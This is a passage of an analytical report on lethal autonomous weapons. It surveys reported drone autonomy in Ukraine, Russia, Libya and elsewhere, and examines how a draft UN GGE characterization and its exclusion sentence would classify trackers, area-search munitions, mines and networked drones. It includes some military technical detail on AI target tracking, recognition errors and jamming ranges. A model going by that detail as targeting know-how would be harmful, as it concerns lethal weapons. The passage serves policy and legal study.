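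Some companies also offer software for tasks between these two cases. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told the New York Times in 2025 that the company had trained software to hunt for a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. Investigators later said the Molniya was built to do something similar. The founder gave no example of a strike using X-Drone's software.

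### Libya, Israel's munitions and the war with Iran

Before 2026, the most cited case was in Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on the country reported on fighting there the year before. It wrote that the Tripoli government's forces had hunted down retreating convoys with armed drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel said that users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

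The panel described how the weapons could work, but it identified no attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target and no person killed that way. News reports nonetheless soon announced the first killing by an autonomous drone. The panel's sentence about the convoys also covered larger aircraft flown by remote pilots, so readers cannot tell which weapon did what. The head of the Turkish manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, but nothing the panel had published proved him wrong. The Libyan case is therefore evidence that a weapon with this reported capability was in a war zone, but not that anyone used the capability there.

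Nobody seriously disputes that the Israeli Harpy is autonomous, and several armies have owned it for decades, but there are few public accounts of it attacking radars in combat. Its successor, the Harop, has a much fuller combat record. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020, and India used it against Pakistan in 2025. But an operator usually chooses the Harop's target through its camera and can call off the attack, and reports of a strike seldom say more than that a Harop was involved.

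The 2026 war with Iran has so far added little evidence about whether weapons in use select their own targets. The United States used LUCAS, an attack drone modelled on the Shahed, in combat for the first time. The US military emphasized the drone's low cost and did not claim that it selected targets. Iran's standard Shaheds do not select targets.

### Whether full autonomy has arrived

Most careful surveys up to the spring of 2026 concluded that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in use. CSIS found none on the battlefield in its study of the war's first three years. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), published in February by the French institute Ifri, found that AI mainly sped up analysis, navigation and terminal guidance while people kept control of lethal decisions. Euromaidan Press reached a similar conclusion that spring after more than a dozen interviews.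 Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told the outlet that automatic decision-making was still missing.

The officials who wanted the technology emphasized its future. In an interview published in May 2026 in *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and promised that countries with them would be safe. Kramer judged that AI in Ukrainian weapons was still at an early stage and was most useful for helping pilots spot targets such as camouflaged tanks. Fedorov's aides said the technology focused mostly on identifying equipment, not soldiers.

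Some of this disagreement is about the standard for calling a weapon autonomous. The New York Times wrote in December 2025 that no publicly known drone automated every step of a combat mission. A captain in the Khartia Brigade had an even more demanding standard, a machine that could stay in the air for a long time and rank several kinds of target by itself. He compared progress towards it to climbing the Empire State Building, with Ukraine on the first floor. Definitions such as the Pentagon's require much less. Even a crude drone that can recognize only propane tanks could select and engage a target. The same New York Times article reported that some drones could already identify targets at the end of a flight without human involvement.

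The rest of the disagreement is mostly about dates. Euromaidan Press defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot, "all in one package", and said that none existed. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus, told the outlet that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and that he expected adoption to grow within 18 months. The autonomous Molniya, as investigators described it a few months later, fits the outlet's definition, which supports his judgment more than the article's headline.

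Poor reliability could still slow that growth. A second National Guard developer, known as Jack, said that nobody had solved all the problems of identification, and that a target only a few pixels wide is very hard to detect. Simple disguises can also confuse recognition software. Stepanenko said that Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft for this purpose after Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in 2025. More recently, Russian troops have painted zebra stripes on vehicles. These measures suggest that Russian commanders regard machine recognition as a real threat, but they do not prove that drones are choosing targets alone, because the stripes might equally confuse software that helps a pilot or keeps a lock on a target.

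The latest reports agree with the summer's evidence but are no more conclusive. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in the weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but her account does not show that the drones used against Kyiv selected their own targets. She also reports that analysts warn Russia has been sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. Daylight flights would be a sensible way to collect images of targets, but this account of Russia's motives is the analysts' interpretation.

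### The record by system

For each weapon, the table starts with the most independent targeting function for which there is evidence of use. The ratings in the last column apply to that function, not to everything a manufacturer or government has said about the weapon.

| System | Most advanced targeting function documented in use | Extent and date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Molniya (Russia) | Sent to find a set type of object at a place that people chose | In use since May 2026; three deaths on 6 July | Fairly strong: wreckage and code, though only Ukrainian officials have described the code |
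| Drone tested in Crimea (Ukraine) | Chooses targets with no radio link | Test strikes by July 2026; no mass production | Moderate: Fedorov's statement, without details |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | Steers itself in the final phase; may also find its own target in an assigned area | Over 10,000 in three months to September 2026, most with AI guidance | Moderate for guidance, weaker for selection: one unnamed source and a general ministry account |
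| Harpy (several armies) | Selects radars by matching their signals | In service for decades | Strong for the capability, thin for combat use |
| Underdog module (Ukraine) | Follows and strikes an object that the pilot marked | Over 50,000 modules by the end of 2025 | Strong for the function, which a reporter saw tested; the number is the company's |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Finishes an attack on a target that the crew chose | Over 1,000 flights by spring 2025 | Strong for the function; the number is the manufacturer's |
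| TFL-1 module (Ukraine) | Steers to a target after the pilot marks it | Mass production announced in September 2025 | Moderate: company statements |
| V2U and AI-equipped Shahed (Russia) | Homes in on a target in the final phase | Reported in 2025 | Moderate: analysts' reports; claims that the V2U selects targets are weaker |
| Tyuvik (Russia) | Strikes after an operator determines the target | Serial production announced in May 2025 | Weak: developers' statements |
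| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Machine vision, with its exact role unclear | In use before 2025 | Weak on what the software does |
| Harop (Azerbaijan, India) | Attacks a target that an operator chose | Combat in 2016, 2020 and 2025 | Strong for use, weak on the mode in each strike |
| Kargu-2 (Libya) | No independent selection established | Fighting in 2020 | The UN panel described a capability, not a particular attack |
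| "Terminator mode" drones (Ukraine) | No independent selection established | One reported test in mid-2024 | Weak: a developer's unconfirmed claim |

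## Drones that finish the attack after a person marks the target

In the best documented AI-guided attacks in Ukraine, a pilot marks something on a video image and the drone flies itself into it. Paragraph 25 normally excludes such a drone because a person chose the target. The exclusion is easy to apply when the drone hits the object that the pilot marked. It is harder if the software found the object before the pilot marked it, if the software loses the object on the way, or if the pilot marked only a place.

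### Following an object and recognizing one

Tracking software can follow an object, whether a tank or a haystack, without identifying it. The pilot puts a box around part of the picture, and the software stores the pattern inside it. In each new video frame, the software looks for the closest match near the last position and moves the box there, while the autopilot steers to keep the box in the centre of the view.

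Developers train a recognition model on many labelled pictures of tanks, trucks and other objects. The model then marks similar shapes in new images, usually with a category and a confidence score, so it can find a tank that nobody has pointed out. CSIS divides automatic target recognition into detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it. When a drone has only a tracker, the pilot detects and classifies targets by eye.

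Many products combine tracking with object recognition. The Fourth Law showed CSIS a video feed in which a pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, which made a red square appear around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. ZIR, a kit from another Ukrainian company, can detect objects and lock on to them by itself from a kilometre away. The objects it can detect include tanks, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Recognition helps a drone stay on the right truck because the software can tell the truck from the bushes behind it, but it also lets the drone find a different truck.

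### Why crews wanted it, and what the pilot can still do

Jamming is the main reason for automating the last part of the flight. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, as Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde. A pilot can therefore mark the target and hand over control before the drone comes within the jammer's range.

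Hills cause a similar problem, because a drone that dives behind one loses its signal even when nobody is jamming it. Pilots told CSIS that the signal can also lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 to 42 metres. A pilot steering by the delayed picture aims at a place the truck has already left, whereas a tracker on the drone works from the current image.

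Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, and it keeps the pilot in control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive and former chair of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, said in 2025 that cables had worked far better than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual conditions (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*).

After lock-on, a pilot using VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, can make small corrections with a control stick, for instance towards thinner armour, as long as the radio link holds. If the link is lost, the pilot can neither correct the attack nor call it off. The remaining flight may be short. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds. It would need 72 seconds to cover the 2,000 metres that NORDA Dynamics gives as the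 range of its newer module, which is long enough for a truck to drive into a village.

### Why a marked target normally takes the drone out

A drone that can only track does not meet the characterization in the opening sentence of paragraph 25, which requires a system to identify, select and engage a target. The drone can engage a target but cannot identify or select one. France based its reading on this requirement, telling the GGE on 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that the characterization covers systems that can identify and select a target once activated and then engage it without human intervention. A system with autonomy in only one part of that process falls outside the characterization.

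France also said that a person's earlier input does not remove a system from the definition if the system can then identify targets with some autonomy. A drone with recognition software may well have that ability, so it needs the exclusion sentence to fall outside the definition. The exclusion applies here because the pilot is one of the people carrying out the attack and the truck the pilot marked is a specific target. The drone is therefore not a LAWS in that attack, though it could be one in another.

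The exclusion sentence was a late addition. In December 2025 the matching subparagraph of the GGE's rolling text provided only that a system still meets the characterization when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Brazil read the new sentence as a way to avoid covering fire-and-forget weapons. If the disputed phrase about the moment of engagement survived into the adopted text, it should make little difference here, because a pilot who hands control to the drone 400 metres from a truck has fixed the moment of the strike to within seconds.

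The Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons leads to the same result, and Sari gives a legal reason for drawing the line there. His article for the Lieber Institute divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information about the object, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the weapon will strike this particular object, a task he calls individuation. A pilot who marks a truck can complete all four before the software takes over, and the software then only has to keep the drone on that truck.

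### When the drone loses the truck

Suppose a pilot marks the second of three army trucks on a road, and a jammer then cuts the link to the drone. If the drone keeps tracking that truck and hits it, the pilot selected the target, so paragraph 25 does not cover the drone, for the same reason it does not cover a fire-and-forget missile.

Now suppose trees hide the trucks for three seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour the marked truck travels about 42 metres, so it is no longer where the tracker last had it. The software widens its search and locks on to the first truck that reappears, which is the third one. The pilot chose the second truck, so in practice the machine selected the third without anyone choosing it, by matching it to a stored image or to the category "truck".

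The answer would be simpler if the drone had found the second truck again. Sari cites a 2025 background paper by the GGE's chair that counts recognizing an intended target among the identification tasks a machine may perform after activation. The drone would have done some identifying, but the pilot would still have selected the target.

The exclusion sentence does not address a switch to the wrong truck, and states could read it in two ways. On the first reading, the drone remains excluded because the pilot determined the target "to be engaged", and the strike counts as a malfunction, like a missile homing on the wrong ship. On the second, the exclusion fails because no person determined the target that the drone actually engaged. The words "to be engaged" refer to the planned attack, which favours the first reading when the switch is a genuine error.

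That reading is much less convincing if the crew knew at launch that the drone would accept a substitute. The crew would then have chosen one particular truck and, as a fallback, any other truck nearby. Under the chair's explanation of 4 September (in the United Nations transcript), that fallback is only a category of targets. The drone would therefore be a LAWS, at least once it began looking for a replacement.

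American policy has a similar weakness because it relies on crews to keep other vehicles out of the area the seeker can sense, which a crew attacking a convoy can hardly do.

Sari writes that when a legal task arises after a weapon is on its way, the weapon can return control to a person, perform the task itself or break off the attack. A jammed drone cannot return control, so its designers must choose between letting it re-acquire the target and making it break off. Breaking off wastes a drone, but FPV drones are cheap and crews already lose most of them without a hit. It also carries some risk, because the drone has to come down somewhere with its explosives still on board.

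A military can make this choice in advance. Sari gives the example of the Israeli SPICE-250, a weapon whose software learns before a strike what types of target look like. Its users set whether it may attack a secondary target. If an FPV drone had a comparable setting, its crew could forbid substitute targets, and the drone would be much easier to keep within the exclusion.

### How well the track holds

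Most published figures on reliability come from people who make or use the equipment.

| System | Result | Who supplied it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Small, cheap FPV drones without AI guidance | 10–15% of most missions succeed; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | About 70–80% of strikes succeed | Officials and manufacturers, in interviews with CSIS |
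| TFL-1, first trial | 10 hits in 10 launches | Test data from one front-line unit, reported by Velhan |
| TFL-1, first combat use by the Nemesis brigade | About half of 20 strikes succeeded | One pilot's account, reported by Velhan |
| VGI-9 | Can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h | Drone manufacturers, in interviews with CSIS |
| ZIR | Accurate to about 90 cm, on targets moving at up to 64 km/h | Apparently the maker's own figures, reported by CSIS |

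Going by the interview figures, ordinary pilots seem to gain much more from the software than experts do. At the midpoint of each range, the success rate rises about sixfold for most crews and almost doubles for the most skilled. These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, and crews may well use drones with the software against easier or different targets.

The TFL-1 results come from very small samples. A module with a true hit rate of 75% would score ten out of ten in about one trial in 18. Ten hits in 20 combat strikes are consistent with a true rate of roughly 27% to 73%. The hit rate still fell enough between the trial and combat to suggest that conditions at the front are harder.

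Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the system his unit tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving targets poorly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. This tracking problem does not necessarily contradict the makers' top speeds, which a drone could reach against a car on a smooth road.

Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartia Brigade, said that trees can confuse the software and that it can mistake a puddle with a metallic glare for a vehicle. These are recognition errors, and a simple tracker would follow a puddle only if the pilot had marked it or the tracking box had slipped onto it. Volkov found the systems most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see.

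Poor equipment and training explain some of the failures. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the drone software company Twist Robotics, said that large-scale use of AI-guided drones began in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. He blamed another company for selling cheap kits without teaching anyone to use them. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his explanation is plausible because soldiers can easily switch on a tracker and still mark targets badly.

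These figures don't separate the causes of a miss, which is their main gap for classifying the weapon. A drone that loses its truck and crashes in a field counts as a miss, and so does one that switches to a farmer's van. If the drone switches to another army truck, the crew might even record a success. The hit rates therefore can't show how often re-acquisition puts a drone on a target that nobody chose.

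### When the software proposes and the pilot agrees

Suppose next that the pilot has not noticed the trucks. The software draws a box around each one, and the pilot accepts one within two seconds. The software detected and classified the truck, but the pilot selected it. The exclusion sentence probably still applies, because the pilot determined the specific target and the wording sets no minimum for how long the pilot takes or how much the pilot knows. The American directive also allows this.

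The default setting could change the drone's classification. If the drone would attack the highest-ranked truck unless the pilot objected, a pilot who did nothing would not have determined anything, and the drone would probably be a LAWS. Two drones could therefore show their crews the same boxes on the screen but fall into different legal categories.

India offered the GGE a stricter reading of the exclusion. According to the United Nations transcript, it supported distinguishing "nominal input" from input that would effectively remove the system's autonomy. On that reading, a hasty tap on a box might be only nominal. But India was explaining its support for the sentence and did not propose a standard for telling the two kinds of input apart.

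Sari had warned of a related loophole before the session. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to count as a LAWS, a token human contribution to any one of those functions might exclude it from the characterization. He recommended deleting "identify" and treating identification as part of selection. The GGE kept all three verbs, so manufacturers still have some incentive to add a confirmation button that changes the attack very little.

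It is doubtful that a pilot can check much in two seconds. Many crews still use analogue video because it is cheap and dependable, but its resolution is poor. The signal delay can be as long as the decision. CSIS reports that software recognizes targets in combat at about one kilometre on average. One enthusiastic user told Radio Svoboda that the pilot may see nothing at that distance. Soldiers can also learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, so the job is open to people with little experience of judging what they see on such a screen.

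These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. This is dangerous because the software makes mistakes. An engineer quoted by Velhan said that reliable performance was "extremely difficult", especially when the software must recognize soldiers on foot without advanced optics. The software may therefore be least reliable when a pilot trusts the box it draws around a distant figure.

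CSIS is more optimistic, arguing that software compensates for tiredness, stress and lack of skill, and lets operators give more attention to difficult decisions. That may be true of operators who use the extra time to examine the target more closely. Strike rates don't measure whether operators make better decisions, because a strike on a wrongly approved van still counts as a hit. A test for automation bias would compare how often pilots wrongly approve targets with and without the software's suggestions, ideally using combat video and the same time limits.

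### When the pilot marks only a place

In the last version of the example, the pilot taps a bend in the road and the drone attacks whichever truck its software finds there. The pilot chose the place but left the software to select the truck. The exclusion sentence applies only if people had already determined that particular truck as the target. Otherwise, the drone is a LAWS if it could kill someone. France's reading also covers the drone because the software identified the target itself, and the Pentagon would call the drone autonomous.

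However, a small enough place can amount to a target. If the pilot sees one parked truck and taps the ground beside it, the truck is the only object the drone can select. Increasing the permitted radius from 10 metres to 100 makes the area a hundred times larger, and it may then contain vehicles the pilot has never seen. Paragraph 25 gives no distance beyond which marking the ground no longer counts as choosing a target. A sensible test would be whether the crew knew of one particular object there and limited the drone to it.

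A drone that only flies to coordinates and explodes, by contrast, selects nothing, even if people chose the coordinates badly. At Borysivka, the target was the whole building that Lipa and Bober marked, so the Bumblebee did not have to choose anything inside it.

### Whether one human choice is enough

Supporters of the exclusion can argue that the person who marks a truck has made the most important decision. Chile told the GGE that the exclusion was crucial for separating autonomous weapons from systems that leave identification or engagement to people. Canada emphasized that people can determine and verify whether a target is lawful. It would also be difficult to write a treaty that covered these drones but left out older homing missiles.

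An FPV pilot may check a target far less than a missile crew does, which weakens the argument from missiles. But a pilot who steers by hand all the way to the target may decide just as quickly, on equally poor video, and know just as little as one who uses AI guidance. Both have the same duty under IHL to verify the target, so there is good reason to treat hurried approval as a problem for training and rules of engagement, however the drone is classified.

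A pilot who steers by hand still has an important advantage over one who locks on from a distance, because the video usually shows more detail as the drone gets closer. The pilot steering by hand can turn away on seeing a child or a medical emblem. If the other pilot loses the link after locking on, the attack goes ahead on the basis of the least detailed picture. The longer the drone steers itself, the less comparable the attack is to a pilot's direct choice. The case for excluding a drone from the definition of autonomous weapons is therefore considerably better if it steers itself for 400 metres than if it does so for two kilometres.

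The exclusion could also remove a safeguard that pilots need. Nigeria listed measures on automation bias and timely deactivation among the strengths of the GGE's June draft, but those measures concerned LAWS, so they would not normally cover a drone whose pilot approved a target too quickly. States could solve this by adopting separate rules on how long a lock may last, whether a drone may accept a substitute target, and what a pilot must be able to see before approving a strike. They would not have to call every homing weapon autonomous to do so.

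Such rules would be difficult to verify, since one product can have several modes. Velhan lists three for the TFL-1: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting and blue for a neural-network mode against armoured vehicles. It is unclear from the names whether the red or blue mode selects a target, and in the demonstration CSIS saw, the pilot chose the truck. ZIR is closer to the boundary because, according to CSIS, its autopilot software can lock on to objects and can also carry out a mission to locate and attack targets in a specified zone without communications. If a drone could do both, its wreckage would rarely show which mode the crew had used.

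## Munitions that search an area for a type of target

Ukraine's ZIR software searches a specified zone for targets without communications, a job that anti-radar munitions have done since the early 1990s. People set the area and the target profile, and the munition selects a matching object within that area. In August 2026, the two main disputes over the exclusion sentence, about groups of targets and about time, concerned such attacks.

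### From radar signals to camera images

An anti-radar munition can find its target fairly easily because a working radar transmits a signal that the munition can detect from far away. Types of radar differ in their frequency and in the length and spacing of their pulses, so the Harpy can compare a signal with those in its library. If the crew switches the radar off, a missile already in flight may lose its target, but a loitering munition can circle until the signal returns.

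The targets are also mostly military by nature. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons mainly against such targets, in places with few civilians. His best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980. But a signal reveals only the type of radar, not whether the radar is next to a clinic.

A Harpy searching an area fits paragraph 25 closely, because it identifies a radar by its signal, selects it by attacking the match and can kill the radar's crew. If the Harpy's operators assign it one radar at a known site, the exclusion sentence normally applies. The United States (2020) made the same distinction in a statement to the GGE, with the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. Under American policy, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank that he or she has identified, but the same missile could count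 as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter in an area and find tanks itself.

By 2023, loitering munitions were used for much more than attacking radars. For *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts collected public information on 24 of them and examined their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers generally said that a person approved each strike, but Bode and Watts found that automation had made it less certain how much control that person had over a particular targeting decision. They also raised concerns about attacks on people, use in populated areas and effects over a wide area. Because they relied on public descriptions, their study is better evidence of what manufacturers offered than of what a crew did in any one strike. It also predates most reports of drones searching for targets with cameras.

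Searching with a camera is harder, because a tank does not transmit a signal that identifies its type. Suppose, using invented rates, that recognition software correctly identifies 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If a pilot has already marked a tank, the software has few chances to make a mistake. But if it searches an area with two tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it will on average make 1.8 correct matches and two false ones, so slightly more than half of its matches will be wrong. Each additional civilian vehicle that the munition passes adds another chance of error. Paragraph 25 does not limit the size of the search area, which largely determines how many civilian vehicles the munition passes.

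### Which groups are specific

Pakistan feared that the exclusion sentence would undo the rule before it if a description such as "enemy tanks in the valley" counted as a specific group. It preferred the chair's wording from March, which mentioned only "the specific target or targets" (United Nations, 2026, transcript of the morning of 31 August).

The ICRC saw the same danger and proposed moving the word "specific" so that the phrase read "group of specific targets". This would show that each military objective must be specific, even when it is one of several. Otherwise, the ICRC feared, states might read the phrase as covering tanks in general. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Brazil, Norway, Austria and several others also preferred the ICRC's wording. Bangladesh added that human control should extend to the specific targets and not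 end with defining a category.

Russia accepted "specific group of targets" as a compromise but refused the ICRC's version. It feared that a whole group could become the target, so that the system would not have to acquire each member. This objection is puzzling because a similar worry had led the ICRC to propose the change. The transcript is machine-made and probably records an interpreter, so the argument may have been clearer in the room, but perhaps not by much, because Brazil then named Russia among the states that wanted to move the word.

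Japan and South Korea agreed with the chair, In den Bosch, that the ICRC's word order would make "group" superfluous. Mexico proposed deleting "group of", which would have produced the wording Pakistan preferred. According to the United Nations (2026) afternoon transcript, Austria much preferred that wording to the chair's, and Switzerland thought it might be a way forward. In den Bosch ended the day prepared to accept either version. On 4 September he was still explaining "specific group of targets", so the word "group" had evidently been kept.

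The choice between these phrases affects fewer weapons than one would expect from the debate. Suppose a crew has located three radars on a ridge and sends one Harpy to attack whichever transmits first. The Harpy falls outside the characterization under both the chair's wording and the ICRC's because the crew has determined all three targets, even though the weapon selects which one to attack. The result under Mexico's wording is less clear because the crew has not determined which radar the Harpy will engage.

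The chair's wording and the ICRC's differ when people have identified a group but not its individual members. Suppose a satellite image shows a column of about 20 vehicles, and a crew sends a munition to hit any one of them. The chair's wording excludes the munition from the definition of an autonomous weapon because the crew has identified a particular formation. The ICRC's wording would exclude it only if the crew had determined that each vehicle was a target. Checking each vehicle would be useful, since one of them might be an ambulance.

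### How far the chair's explanation goes

In den Bosch's explanation is slightly stricter than the statement Pakistan had requested, which covered only groups determined "solely" by target characteristics. A government could have avoided Pakistan's version by adding a place and a time, such as every tank in this valley before midnight. In den Bosch's test as chair, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, is whether the system itself determines which objects to attack within a category or class, so adding a place and a time does not change the result.

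A harder case is a crew that knows a brigade keeps its trucks in a certain depot but has not seen which trucks are there today. The depot's trucks are a particular group in ordinary speech, but nobody has identified any of them. Vehicles can also join a column after the crew has seen it, and In den Bosch did not say whether the crew's choice covers the added vehicles.

The distinction is harder to apply because most recognition models are trained to recognize types of object, not individual ones. A crew that wanted to attack six particular tanks would probably tell the munition to look for tanks inside a box on the map, and it would give the same instruction, perhaps with a larger box, to attack any tank. Pakistan was therefore right about practice, even if the chair read the text correctly. The two missions differ in what the crew had seen before launch, and an investigator would need the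 crew's records to prove that difference.

Norway said the relationship between the exclusion sentence and the rule before it was not entirely clear, and called this "constructive ambiguity" that states could address later. Such ambiguity helps diplomats reach consensus but gives little guidance to an army that must classify a weapon before using it.

### How a judgment about a target loses value

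A crew that chooses a single lawful target can still lose track of it. Ireland told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers. A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone sees an army truck, and a munition begins looking for it 40 minutes later. At 30 kilometres an hour, the truck could have travelled 20 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres, roughly half the size of Luxembourg. The area grows with the square of the delay, so it would be about 80 square kilometres after ten minutes and 5,000 after 80. An FPV drone that steers itself for the last 400 metres might need 14 seconds to cover that distance. In that time the truck could travel about 120 metres, and the circle would cover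 less than 0.05 square kilometres.

The circle is an upper limit on the area to search, because trucks mostly keep to roads and a crew may know where this one is going. But a single munition could not search the whole circle. Flying at 100 kilometres an hour with a camera that covers a strip one kilometre wide, it would examine 100 square kilometres an hour, while after 40 minutes the circle is growing by more than 3,700 square kilometres an hour.

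The crew must therefore guess where the truck went, and the munition will probably attack the first vehicle that matches. If there is one similar truck per ten square kilometres, the circle contains about 125. Unless the software can distinguish the chosen truck from the others, the munition is in effect searching for a type of target, even though its crew chose a specific truck.

This problem does not arise if the target stays still, but the situation around it can still change. A parked radar will be in the same place six hours later, but a family may have taken shelter beside it, or its crew may have surrendered. For this reason, Brazil argued that a munition able to loiter for hours or days before striking a specific target presents challenges "effectively indistinguishable" from those of autonomy. It was most concerned about weapons designed for use against people.

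The rule of proportionality adds a legal difficulty. Sari argues that attackers can assess proportionality only for a target they have verified as a military objective, so a crew that has not finished verifying the target at launch cannot finish assessing proportionality then either. He also cites a 2021 SIPRI study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, which left open how long an assessment remains valid after a weapon's activation. That time probably varies, since an assessment of a radar on an empty hill should remain valid longer than one of a truck in a town.

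Cook had earlier proposed, in *Taming Killer Robots*, judging human control by three factors: time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are closely linked in the truck example, because a longer delay means the munition may have to search a larger area.

### What became of Brazil's proposal

Brazil wanted the exclusion sentence to end with the words "and the time and circumstances of the engagement". In den Bosch shortened this to "and the moment of engagement" that afternoon.

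The choice of phrase would matter for a Harpy waiting for one known radar. The crew cannot determine the moment of the strike because it depends on when the enemy switches the radar on, so the Harpy would be a LAWS if the text said "moment". The American phrase, "the timing of the attack", might exclude it. The United States explained that planners may be unable to fix the exact moment but should consider timing and set limits on it, and a three-hour window could meet that standard. Under the British phrase, "circumstances of engagement", whether the Harpy is a LAWS would depend on how well the crew could foresee conditions at the site.

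Each of the three phrases had weaknesses. Bangladesh warned that a crew might satisfy even the word "moment" by setting a broad period and leaving the timing of the strike within it to the munition. South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances of a future engagement and suggested "anticipated" or "general" circumstances. India asked what the term meant and where it came from. "Circumstances" still seems the best of the three for Brazil's purpose, because a strike at the planned time can hit a site that has changed completely.

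The table shows how the exclusion sentence applies to six missions, with and without the chair's phrase, assuming that each munition can identify, select and engage targets by itself and can kill someone. The answers are inferences from the wording and In den Bosch's explanation.

| Mission | No words about time | With "and the moment of engagement" |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching an area for any hostile radar | LAWS | LAWS |
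| Harpy waiting for one known radar to transmit | Not a LAWS | LAWS |
| Harpy sent against whichever of three located radars transmits first | Not a LAWS | LAWS |
| Optical munition looking for one truck last seen 40 minutes ago | Not a LAWS, but disputable if it would accept a similar truck | LAWS |
| Optical munition sent against any vehicle in a column that people have seen | Not a LAWS | Probably a LAWS |
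| Optical munition searching a map square for any tank | LAWS | LAWS |

Singapore and India preferred to deal with time elsewhere in the text. Singapore pointed out that a later paragraph, on the use of LAWS, already covered geographical scope, duration, the scale of the operation and types of target. That is a sensible place for such limits, because rules on use can vary with the weapon and the setting, whereas a definition must either include a weapon or exclude it. But the paragraph applies only to LAWS, so if the exclusion sentence removes a munition from the characterization, those limits do not apply to it, regardless of how long it flies.

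The transcripts do not establish which option prevailed, but Pakistan's bargaining is a further hint that the group dropped the words about time. On 31 August, Pakistan offered to stop asking for "group of specific targets" if the chair confirmed that people must determine both the target and the moment. Four days later, In den Bosch put on record an understanding of "group" much like the one Pakistan had wanted, and did not mention time. That would make sense if the phrase about time had been dropped and Pakistan still needed reassurance about groups. But Austria criticized last-minute changes when it spoke at the United Nations preparatory committee, so the drafts of 31 August are an uncertain guide to the final text.

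If the words about time were in fact removed, a munition sent after one truck can fall outside paragraph 25 even if it flies until its fuel runs out.

### Mines and sensor-fused munitions

The United Kingdom objected to "moment" partly because nobody determines the precise moment at which a mine explodes. This is true, but it has little effect on whether a mine is a LAWS. Soldiers who lay a minefield rarely know which vehicle will drive into it, so they have not determined a specific target. The exclusion sentence therefore would not exempt their mines, with or without a reference to time, and whether the mines are LAWS depends on the chapeau.

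A simple pressure mine does not seem to meet the chapeau, because it identifies nothing. It also does not select anything in the ordinary sense, which Sari defines as choosing between alternatives by some set of criteria.

Some mines use sound or vibration to distinguish types of vehicle, so they can attack a tank and let a car pass. This means they probably meet the chapeau, as the CAPTOR naval mine would. These mines stay in one place but may wait for months. By then the front may have moved, and the next heavy tracked vehicle could be a bulldozer clearing rubble. States may prefer to regulate mines under their own CCW protocol, but the chapeau does not exempt them.

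Sensor-fused munitions such as the American CBU-105 resemble the Harpy more closely. Their submunitions find vehicles without an operator's help, so whether they count as LAWS usually depends on the exclusion sentence. The weapon is not a LAWS if a pilot releases it over a tank column that people have identified, because the column is a specific group. If the pilot releases it over a wood where tanks may be hiding, it is a LAWS, because people have chosen only a place and a type of target.

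In either case the search lasts seconds and covers a small area, so the pilot's assessment has little time to become outdated. Without wording about time, paragraph 25 would cover a weapon that searches a wood for a few seconds but leave out one that searches for a single truck all afternoon.

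## Single machines, swarms and networks

A Harpy carries its sensor, software and warhead in one airframe, so the weapon system is easy to identify. Drones that share information are harder to classify. One drone may find a truck, software on the ground may select it as a target, and a second drone may hit it. A definition that covered only machines that do all three jobs would exclude both drones and the software.

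### The robot in the picture

The official US definition of an autonomous weapon covers much more than the platform that fires the munition, as Conn (2016) points out in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*. The public often associates the term with the Terminator, Conn writes, but no official definition requires a humanoid form.

Conn cites no survey, but the terms people use support the point. The main campaign for a treaty is called Stop Killer Robots. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* is about Ukrainian weapons such as drones. The reported Ukrainian test known as "Terminator mode" involved ten drones.

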